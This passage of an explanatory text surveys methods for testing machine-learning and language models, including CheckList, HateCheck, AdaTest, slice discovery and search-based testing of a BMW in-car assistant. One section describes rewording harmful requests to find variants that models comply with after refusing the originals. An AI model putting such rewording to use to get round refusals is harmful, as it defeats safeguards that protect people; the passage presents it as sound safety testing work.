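equals 1, which requires that the two sentences mean the same thing and that the model's answer changes. This is a metamorphic test in which software looks for the paraphrase that breaks the relation. To produce candidates, the researchers used models that translate between English and Portuguese or French.

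A developer can't learn much from a single odd rewording, so the method also looks for general rules. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), it extracts short replacements, written as words or parts of speech, from the successful rewordings and discards those that tend to change the meaning. It then picks rules that flip many predictions without repeating each other, and a person decides which are bugs.

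Some of the rules made only tiny changes. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, changing "What is" to "What's" turned 1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and doubling the question mark did so for 3%. The model answered "1,230 km" to "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" when a second question mark was added. In a model that answers questions about pictures, changing "What" to "Which" turned 3.9% of the correct answers into wrong ones, probably because the training set contained no questions beginning with "Which".

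The software couldn't reliably judge meaning. On average, experts accepted only 8.7 of its 20 proposed rules for questions about pictures, though they accepted 17.3 of 20 for film reviews. But the accepted rules caused three to four times as many mistakes as the rules experts wrote themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained both models. On reworded inputs, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. The reworded inputs came from the same rules as the new training data, so the result shows that retraining mostly removed those particular bugs but provides little evidence about other rewordings.

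### The CheckList grid

Rewording inputs tests for only one kind of failure. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020, gives testers a grid to fill in. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and simple logic. The columns are three types of test. The table gives an example of each type for a sentiment model, with the failure rate of Google's commercial service.

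| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Google's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple sentences with known labels | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't affect the output | Replace one place name with another in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other | Add "You are lame" to a tweet; the sentiment shouldn't become more positive | 34.6% |

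A minimum functionality test resembles a unit test for a small piece of code. The other two types are metamorphic tests, so they work on unlabelled text, here tweets addressed to airlines. To avoid counting tiny fluctuations, the researchers recorded an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

Not every cell in the grid makes sense for every task. Negation, for instance, has no obvious invariance test, because adding "not" should usually change the answer. The grid is mainly useful for getting testers to consider each cell in turn.

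### From a template to a failure rate

The first example in the table comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each pair of braces is a slot with its own list of words. If the lists contain two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two positive verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), software combines them into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All 12 should be negative, so the tester writes the label once. If a model classifies nine of them as positive or neutral, its failure rate is 9/12, or 75%.

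Longer word lists soon produce hundreds of sentences. To help testers fill these lists, CheckList uses a language model to suggest words for a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists to reuse in other templates. Varied wording matters because a model may handle "didn't" correctly but fail on "can't say I".

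### What the first tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on film reviews. The numbers below are failure rates on three kinds of negation.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
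| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

In the first two rows, a model passed if it answered either "positive" or "neutral". Even by this lenient standard, the commercial services failed almost every time when the negation came at the end of the sentence. Their owners marketed them for use on social media and tested them regularly, but the research models did better on nearly all the tests that didn't require a neutral answer.

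The research models' benchmark scores did not reveal this. About 18% of the sentences in their validation set contained some form of negation, and on those BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. A model can often label a real review that contains "not" correctly without handling the negation, because the review usually contains other clues that the template removes.

The researchers found similar gaps when the task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. Both research models had scored above human accuracy on the benchmark for this task, yet RoBERTa failed 78% of the tests in which one question had an extra word that changed its meaning, such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" Swapping the order of the two questions, which has no bearing on whether they are duplicates, changed 4.4% of BERT's answers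 and 2.2% of RoBERTa's.

These results are now history, and nobody should take them as a description of current services.

### Whether the grid helps testers

The researchers who designed the grid also wrote those tests, so it was unclear how well other people could use it. They first invited the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers had reported. It came up with about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't considered, such as hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version.

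The trial was realistic but had no comparison group. With five hours of concentrated testing and expert help, the team might have found new bugs using any method. The lead researcher also worked at Microsoft.

In a second, better-controlled study, eighteen people with experience of language models, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. They wrote only minimum functionality tests. One third received no special help, one third received descriptions of the capabilities, and one third received those descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions.

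| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the person who found it rated it at least 3 out of 5, "worth investigating and fixing". Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and produced nearly identical totals, which suggests that people had not overrated their own discoveries.

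Most of the improvement came from the list, which raised the number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates added only 0.7, which is within the variation between participants, and six people per group is too few to measure such a small difference reliably. The results suggest that the unaided testers' main problem was failing to think of things to test, which a page of prompts can partly solve.

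### Suites for particular fields

The general list doesn't cover what matters in a specialised job. For *HateCheck*, a suite for models that detect hate speech, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation software flagged people who quoted hateful posts to criticise them. The team used the interviews and earlier research to draw up 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hateful post and 11 for harmless posts that look similar.

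The researchers then had five trained annotators label each case to check the intended labels. They dropped any case on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases. They tested two BERT models, which had the same design but were trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each model classified correctly.

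| Kind of post | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly states hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Rejects a hateful statement ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quotes hate in order to denounce it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
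| Says something positive about a group | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% |

SiftNinja does very well on the second row, but only because it labelled nearly everything as harmless, including 91% of the hateful posts. The paired design exposes this, since a model that rarely flags anything will fail one half of a pair, as will a model that reacts only to certain words.

*HateCheck* deliberately leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful and a test needs a clear label. A perfect score therefore would not show that a model can handle such jokes, which are probably the hardest posts for moderators to judge.

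Other groups adapted the idea to more languages and subjects. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. The suite has 36,582 cases in total, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Some tests don't transfer directly between languages because reclaimed slurs have no direct equivalent in most of them, and misspellings work differently in Arabic and Chinese writing. In medicine, Betty van Aken and colleagues used CheckList to study how clinical models respond to certain changes in their input.

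*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) presents similar tests for an agent that plays a strategy game. The agent plans by predicting what will happen next, and the tests check those predictions against the rules of the game, so they require access to the agent's planning as well as its moves. One rule is that a base's health can never increase. In a single game that the agent lost, 26,540 of its 103,520 predictions broke this rule for one enemy base, although the agent won 80% to 90% of its games overall. Seven graduate students then wrote 126 rules after a half-hour tutorial. Sixteen of those rules were wrong, so a failed test may be the tester's mistake.

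### Letting a model write the suite

Writing templates by hand is slow. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, cite an estimate that one person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities. Some tools, such as AdaTest, have a language model suggest tests to a person, but *AutoTestForge* automates nearly the whole process:

1. A language model writes sentence patterns, word lists and labels.
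2. CheckList fills in the patterns, and a second model replaces some of the words to add variety.
3. Five classifiers label each case. If all five agree with the intended label, the software discards the case as too easy. If three or four agree, it keeps the case. If fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites it.
4. The software adds synonyms, references to religion or nationality, typos and deliberately adversarial edits, and again discards the cases that all five classifiers get right.

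Xing and colleagues tested four small sentiment models with their own suite and with CheckList's cases. The average failure rate was 30.9% with their suite and 16.0% with CheckList's cases. They interpret the higher rate as better error detection.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because discarding easy cases raises the failure rate without finding any new bugs. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 2%. The five classifiers all pass 900 of the cases, including five that the model fails. Discarding those 900 leaves 100 cases, of which the model fails 15, so its failure rate rises to 15% even though the suite now contains fewer of its failures. Two of the four sentiment models in the comparison were also among the five classifiers. The filter kept cases that at least one of the five got wrong, which raises the failure rates of those two models in particular.

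The added edits may also damage the test cases. A separate quality classifier rated 2% of one set of sentences as low quality before processing and 47% afterwards. Replacing a word can also change a sentence's meaning. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious" becoming "acceptable" and describe a filter that reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, failed 2.2% of the sentiment cases from human-written templates, and 37.4% after *AutoTestForge* had expanded and filtered them. The first figure suggests that GPT-4o can handle most of the simple sentences that commercial services got wrong in 2019. CheckList's public tests may have been in its training data, but a general improvement in handling language is a simpler explanation. The second figure probably reflects a mix of real weaknesses, selection effects, garbled text and doubtful labels, in unknown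 proportions.

### Elementary tests for current models

The best models in late 2026 rarely fail simple questions about text, so newer suites test for rarer failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, more than half of which include a picture. A typical task is to count the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each testing one skill in slightly different ways. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would succeed on all four prompts in a family four times each, or 16 runs in a row.

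OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single tries correctly and would get all 16 right for 92.4% of families. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. A suite that runs each test once can easily miss this inconsistency.

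CheckList's grid groups tests by capability, such as negation, on the assumption that a model that fails one case is likely to fail similar ones. This described the services that failed nearly every sentence of a certain form well, but it fits current models less well. GPT-6.2 Astra would get a given prompt right on all four tries 97.5% of the time. If failures within a family of four prompts were independent, the score for whole families would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%. The actual score is only slightly higher, at 92.4%. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had just one prompt that the model failed.

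The faults followed a pattern, though. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few problems. Something specific in that variant made it hard, but you can't tell what it was from the name of the skill.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a panel of five to seven earlier models failed it, so the scores don't estimate how often people meet such errors in everyday use. The selection may also have favoured prompts with an unusual catch, which would make failures within a family look less related than they are. The researchers are keeping 432 of the 544 prompts private to stop future models from learning the answers.

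### How much a pass or a failure proves

A failure rate depends on the mix of test cases in the suite as well as on the model. Microsoft's service failed 18.8% of the sentences like "The food is not poor" and all of those with the negation at the end. Its failure rate on negation would be 59.4% in a suite with equal numbers of each, but 26.9% in a suite with nine of the simpler sentences for every one with the negation at the end. Neither figure measures how often the service misread real customers, because nobody chose the proportions to match what customers write. Failure rates are much more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same suite.

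Test results also depend on a model's settings, so a developer who tests one setting and deploys another can't rely on the results. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash would get all 16 runs right for 8.0% of the families in *Humanity's First Exam* with reasoning switched off, and for 44.7% with reasoning set to high.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a model passes 200 cases drawn at random from a template, its true failure rate on that template could still be 1.5%, since a model with that rate would pass all 200 about one time in 20. The result also applies only to sentences that the template can produce. The commercial sentiment services passed CheckList's simplest fairness test by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Röttger and colleagues recommend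 using *HateCheck* to supplement, not replace, testing on held-out posts from real users.

A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause may lie in parameters trained on data the tester has never seen. Comparing models can narrow the possibilities. The two BERT models in the *HateCheck* study had the same design, but one got 34.9% of the cases about women right and the other 52.3%, which suggests that their training data was at least partly responsible.

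Comparing tests can also help explain a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when he was the one who wasn't a doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when she wasn't. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Much of the apparent trouble with negation was therefore a stereotype about jobs. The tests can't show whether the model learned that stereotype from the general text it was first trained on or from the later question-answering data.

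## Searching for failures nobody thought to test

A tester can write a CheckList suite only for behaviours they think of. Failure search is meant to find problems in the behaviours they miss. It either searches existing data for groups of inputs that a model handles badly, or generates thousands of new inputs and keeps the ones that make the model fail. Generating inputs has become easy, so the hard part is now deciding which outputs are wrong, known as the test oracle problem.

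### Slices that a person could name

A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may learn to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. It then tends to miss patients who have no drain, and missing an untreated collapsed lung could be fatal. Hospital records often don't mention whether a drain is visible, so nobody can simply compare the model's accuracy on X-rays with and without drains.

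Slice discovery looks for such groups automatically. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define a model $h$ as underperforming on a slice $S$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=1\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid S=0\big] - \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is a score such as accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap worth reporting. The condition is too easy to meet by itself, because any pile of the model's mistakes satisfies it. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person could name. Domino tries to meet both requirements in three steps:

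1. **Embed.** A separate network, trained on pictures paired with captions, turns each input into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar numbers, and so do a picture and a text that describes it.
2. **Slice.** A clustering method groups inputs by these numbers, their correct labels and the model's predictions. Using the labels and predictions helps separate the mistakes from correct answers that look much the same.
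3. **Describe.** Domino looks for words whose numbers match the cluster's. If a bird detector raises false alarms on empty skies, the description might be "sky".

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem had a known slice of data on which the model did worse, because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or broke a correlation in the data. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35% of the problems. It missed the other 64% even though every slice had a name. Counting some of these as misses may be unfair, since a trained model can have other weak slices that nobody planted. To reduce this problem, the researchers also simulated models whose other errors were random.

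Any search over many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are random, a group of 20 inputs has about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors, so about four in 100 such groups would appear to have an error rate of at least 25%. An investigator should therefore measure a suspicious group again on new data before trying to explain it.

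People also have to interpret the slices. In 2023 Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery methods and asked them to work out where an object detector underperformed. The slices helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but people still had trouble forming a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures. This is hard because the pictures have many things in common, and only one of those things may affect the model's performance.

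Ordinary text can supply the labels for testing language models, because it already contains the correct next word. BehaviorBox, which Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig released in 2025, uses this to compare two models. It finds groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicts better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. An average over a whole collection of text would hide differences this specific. Because BehaviorBox looks for differences between the models, it could miss a weakness that both share.

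Slice discovery also can't find a group that isn't in the data. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets the user describe a group in words and then retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. This extends the search well beyond the original test set, but the user has to think of somewhere to start.

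### Turning a suspicion into a program

Domino's descriptions are loose suggestions, but *UNMASK* writes each of its suggestions as a small program that returns yes or no for any text, so it can be checked against the whole training set. A language model is given batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". Software then repairs faulty programs, merges duplicates and tests whether each pattern is associated with a particular label. Repeating the test on a separate part of the data removes many of the patterns that matched a label only by chance.

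The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction there: its presence multiplies the odds of that label by 2.86. To find out whether a trained model relies on the word, *UNMASK* looks at examples where the cue is present and points to the wrong label. For a cue $b$ and its associated label $y_k$, it computes

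$$r_{\text{present}} = P\big(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b(x) = 1,\ y \neq y_k\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $y$ the correct label. Suppose 200 pairs contain "never" but aren't contradictions. If the model calls 60 of them contradictions, the rate is 30%. If it makes that mistake in only 10% of comparable pairs without the word, it is probably relying on "never", although pairs with the word might also be harder for some other reason.

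In the last step, a controlled replay, GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The cue's program confirms that the cue is gone, and a model from a different company checks that the label is still correct. *UNMASK* then measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls, and accepts the cue as a cause only if the average fall is large enough and statistically significant.

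Ten cues reached this stage on MNLI. Three were versions of word overlap between the sentences, a sign that the second followed from the first. The replay confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network with better pretraining. The remaining cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction were 10 times higher when this cue was present, but neither network relied on it, so anyone ranking the cues by correlation alone would have wasted time on it.

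On film reviews, *UNMASK* tested 13 words and phrases strongly associated with one sentiment and confirmed none as shortcuts. The paper presents this as a sign that the check works, because sentiment words are legitimate evidence. These words indeed aren't shortcuts, but the model may still use them. A rewrite that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, and the model may respond to those instead.

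*UNMASK* also does not propose shortcuts based on topic or writing style, because they are hard to express as yes-or-no programs. An edit may change more than the cue, and when several cues occur together the method removes them all at once, which can overstate the effect of each. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label, which is good enough to trust an average over many examples but not every single case.

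### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure a test suite by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. A line that no test has run could contain anything. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks with DeepXplore. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, they defined neuron coverage as

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ activates } n \text{ above a threshold}\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

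DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It follows gradients to alter the input, for example by changing the lighting in a photograph, until one network disagrees with the others and previously inactive neurons switch on. If two networks label the same picture differently, at least one is wrong, so DeepXplore was able to find thousands of errors without anyone labelling the new pictures. It would be much less useful for the ship model from the first section if the other networks had learned from the same agency's photographs, because they could all rely on the watermark and agree on the wrong answer.

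Coverage has turned out to be a poor goal. Unlike a line of code, which either runs or doesn't, a neuron contributes to many different outputs, and the fault may lie in a combination of neurons. Two inputs could be enough to switch on each of 20 neurons once, but those neurons have about a million on-off combinations. A test suite could activate every neuron in the ship model even if every ship image in the suite had a watermark.

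Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage directly in 2020. They added a term rewarding higher coverage to existing methods for generating difficult inputs, and compared the resulting test suites. Increasing coverage led to suites that found fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and produced predictions concentrated in fewer classes. This is strong evidence against generating tests to raise coverage, but it doesn't rule out other uses of a network's internals, such as searching for shortcut features with transcoders.

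### A language model proposes and a person judges

People can quickly tell whether a test is fair but are slow to invent one, while a language model can write hundreds in moments, many of them bad. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built AdaTest around this difference. Its testing loop works as follows:

1. The user starts with a few tests on one topic, which the model under test may well pass.
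2. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, usually with the ones closest to failing at the end, where they have the most influence.
3. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar tests.
4. AdaTest runs them all on the model and sorts them by how badly it did.
5. The user looks at the top few, discards unfair ones and files the rest under topics. These seed the next round.

The search can therefore start with a test that passes easily and move gradually towards a failure. One user of a commercial sentiment service began with "This is not good", which the service rated as positive with zero confidence. The user then accepted a suggested complaint about a pizza, which raised the confidence to 0.28, and one about a Thai escargot, which raised it to 0.60. The confidence reached 0.94 with "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

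Ribeiro and Lundberg also started AdaTest from the simple fairness tests that Microsoft's service had passed in the CheckList study. After one round of suggestions, they found that the service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. The earlier tests had missed this failure because their template covered only one way of stating an identity.

To compare AdaTest with CheckList, the researchers asked ten people with experience of language models to find as many failures as they could in eight-minute sessions, half with each tool. The participants tested the sentiment service and GPT-2, used as an autocomplete. After removing invalid tests and near-duplicates, the researchers counted about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The improvement appeared on every topic, which makes it fairly convincing despite the small group.

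A second study reported a tenfold gain with AdaTest for 24 people with no technical background, who looked for harmless political statements that a moderation service labelled toxic. This figure is less certain because everyone spent five minutes working without suggestions before spending ten with AdaTest, so they had already learned something about the service. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold gain, so AdaTest would still account for at least a fourfold gain.

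The same study found that a person can be the oracle only for things they know about, a limit that faster suggestions don't remove. Participants wrote statements for their own political side and for the other side. Reviewers were only half as likely to say they might post a statement written for their side when someone from the other side had written it.

AdaTest also has a second loop, for repairs, and a later tool called CoDev supports several people working on the same model. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, focused on the search for failures. They thought AdaTest gave users too little control, because it wrote tests "similar" to the existing ones without letting users specify in what respect. Their version, AdaTest++, lets users ask for tests in plain words and shows all the topics as a tree with counts of passes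 and failures. It also offers five fill-in prompts based on how six experts on algorithmic harm had worked. With one of these, a user who suspects that the model gets "they try hard, but they are always late" wrong can request 20 more sentences that follow the same pattern.

Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each and found 0.83 failures a minute. Rastogi and colleagues report rates from earlier studies of 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest, so there is no sign that AdaTest++ is faster. The study had no comparison group, and its users had a harder task because they had to find their own topics. Together they covered 26 topics, which suggests breadth, but it is not known how many they would have covered with the original AdaTest.

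The most informative addition was a third button, "Not sure", next to "Pass" and "Fail". People who tested a question-answering bot used it for about one saved test in eight. For instance, the bot answered "32" to a question that stated that 2 times 8 is 18 and then asked for 4 times 8. Users also recorded a failure when the bot named Radiohead as the best band, though other people might call that a harmless answer to a silly question. With only two buttons, the failure count would have hidden all these doubts.

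### Evolutionary search on a car assistant

A search can only go so far if a person has to read every suggestion. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a language model and lets the search run unattended for hours. The paper tests this method on a BMW in-car assistant that finds restaurants, bars and other places.

STELLAR searches for requests that an assistant answers badly. It describes each request by its content (type of place, cuisine, rating), its style (polite, slangy, indirect) and disturbances such as missing words, "hm", or a word replaced by one that sounds the same. For navigation, these features allow 11,664,000 combinations, far too many to try. STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations and has GPT-4o mini turn each into a sentence. For example, "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite" might become "Could you please find me an Italian bar with a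 rating of 4?" STELLAR then gives the sentences to the assistant, scores the answers and makes new combinations from those with the worst scores. If requests for an Italian restaurant and a German bar both got bad scores, it may swap their cuisines. It also changes some features at random, and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

Two scores determine whether an answer fails. One compares the place that the assistant returned with the one requested. The other comes from GPT-4o mini acting as judge:

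$$f_1 = 0.55\,R + 0.30\,D + 0.15\,P$$

$R$ stands for relevance, $D$ for directness and $P$ for whether the answer offers a next step. An answer fails if either score is below 0.75. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a relevant answer with a helpful next step still fails when it is very wordy, because its score is only 0.70. The researchers fitted these weights to BMW employees' overall verdicts on sample answers, then checked them with experts at the company. BMW may have good reasons to mark down long answers given in a moving car, but a reader may take "failure" to mean something more serious, such as sending a driver to the wrong town.

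In runs of two to three hours, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, which included random sampling and a method that systematically covers combinations of four features. The researchers sorted the BMW assistant's failures into nine types and showed them to an engineer with seven years of experience testing such systems, who found all nine realistic. Testers had already seen six of the types often and a seventh in another form. In the two new types, the assistant misread a garbled name or read out technical text, such as an instruction to apply a payment filter. Because BMW had already been testing the assistant, finding two new types is a useful result, and probably a more informative one than the ratio.

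Breeding from the worst cases may lead the search to find the same fault hundreds of times. To avoid this, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), uses a search that keeps an archive of failures and favours requests unlike those in it. The search also regularly replaces weak candidates with new ones, chosen either at random or by taking whichever of several candidates is furthest from the archive. The table shows the results for the BMW navigation assistant after two hours, averaged over three underlying language models.

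| Search method | Failures found | Share of failure clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 196 | 94% |
| With diversity, random replacements | 143 | 98% |
| With diversity, most distant replacements | 147 | 99% |
| Combinations of four features | 122 | 94% |
| Random sampling | 125 | 94% |

To compute the last column, the researchers pooled all the failures, clustered them by the wording of request and answer, and drew samples of equal size from each method. Across all five systems, the version with the most distant replacements and random sampling each reached 78% of the clusters on average, while plain STELLAR reached 72%. Using equal samples slightly understates the value of guided search because it ignores the larger total number of failures that guided search finds. Even so, random sampling is a strong alternative for learning how many different things can go wrong, and it needs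 very few resources.

Guiding the search doesn't always increase the total number of failures found, either. On a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating, the version with the most distant replacements found 147 failures on average, and random sampling found 144. A team with a similar system should run random sampling first and then check whether a more elaborate method does better.

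### How many of the failures are real?

All these totals depend on the judge. GPT-4o mini, which judged the navigation assistant, scored 0.71 against the majority view of ten BMW employees, on a scale where 1 would mean flagging every bad answer and no good ones. Such errors do more harm in evolutionary search than in an ordinary test, because the search builds new requests from those that scored badly, including any whose answers the judge wrongly marked as bad.

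*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats statements in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as a specification. System cards are the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models behave. The researchers found 56 safety claims in the sections they covered, but only 29 could be tested by sending the model a prompt. A standard safety benchmark had a relevant prompt for 17 of those 29. This kind of coverage is more informative than neuron coverage because each gap is a specific safety claim that the benchmark doesn't test.

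The researchers then took 97 harmful requests that a model should refuse, used software to reword them into 1,836 variants, and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the variant. Three automated judges classified each answer by majority vote and flagged 312 cases, and three people reviewed every flagged case.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| The variant no longer had the original's harmful intent | 159 |
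| The intent was the same or unclear, but the model hadn't really complied | 94 |
| Reviewers were unsure or couldn't agree | 40 |
| Real failure | 19 |

Only 19 of the flagged cases, or 6%, were real failures. Counting every unsettled case as a failure would raise the total to 59, or 19%. Among the 3,417 variants whose originals the models had refused, counting only the real failures lowers the failure rate from 9.1% to 0.6%. The 19 failures still matter because the researchers count them as evidence against six of the nine claims they could test this way. The count of six is less certain, because reviewers often disagreed about whether a refusal was the right test of a claim.

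In a sample of 150 variants produced by the rewording software, 89% had kept the harmful intent, but among the flagged cases only 28% had. A variant that has become harmless should get a helpful answer, so faulty variants are overrepresented among the apparent failures. The BMW studies probably have the same problem. Experts judged 93.5% of a sample of navigation requests valid, but a garbled request is more likely than a clear one to get a poor answer, so the share of invalid requests among the failures could be well above 6.5%. Cho and colleagues found a milder case when they checked failures of their metamorphic tests by hand and only about 60% were real.

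A judge's flags also become less reliable as the model being tested improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, it flags 90 of them plus 45 good ones, so two thirds of its flags are correct. If a better model gives only 10 bad answers, the judge flags 9 of them plus about 50 good ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. The number of flags falls only from 135 to about 59, even though the number of bad answers fell tenfold.

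Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. With three independent judges like this one, a majority vote would wrongly flag only 0.7% of good answers, and more than half the flags for the better model would be correct. But Moshood and colleagues already used a majority vote of three judges. Those judges checked only whether an answer complied, so adding more of them couldn't have detected that a variant had become harmless. They were also often wrong about compliance on the same answers. Rerunning the flagged prompts wouldn't have exposed these errors either, because the judges flagged about 80% of the repeat answers too.

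A better remedy is to check the input and the output separately, and to avoid a judge where a plain comparison will do. The car-control tests compare the windows, lights and temperature after a request with the requested settings, and check that nothing else has changed. A program can do this without interpreting any language, provided the request expressed the intended change.

People still need to check the rest, though not every case. Checking a random 50 of the 312 flags would have found only about three real failures, which would have shown that the raw count was far too high. AdaTest avoids much of the problem by having a person review tests during the search, but this makes the search much smaller.

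Reviewers should also check some of the answers that the judges passed. Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the flagged cases, so no person checked the other 3,100 or so. If 1% of those were real failures, the judges would have missed 31, more than the 19 that reviewers confirmed in the whole search.

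## Finding why a deployed model failed

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Umang Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people who use explanation tools at work are mostly engineers debugging a model. It draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Companies rarely showed explanations to the people affected by a decision. The interviews weren't a random sample, and they predate modern chatbots.

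An engineer who receives a customer complaint may not know whether anything is wrong, and the model is only one of several parts that could have failed.

### From a complaint to a cause

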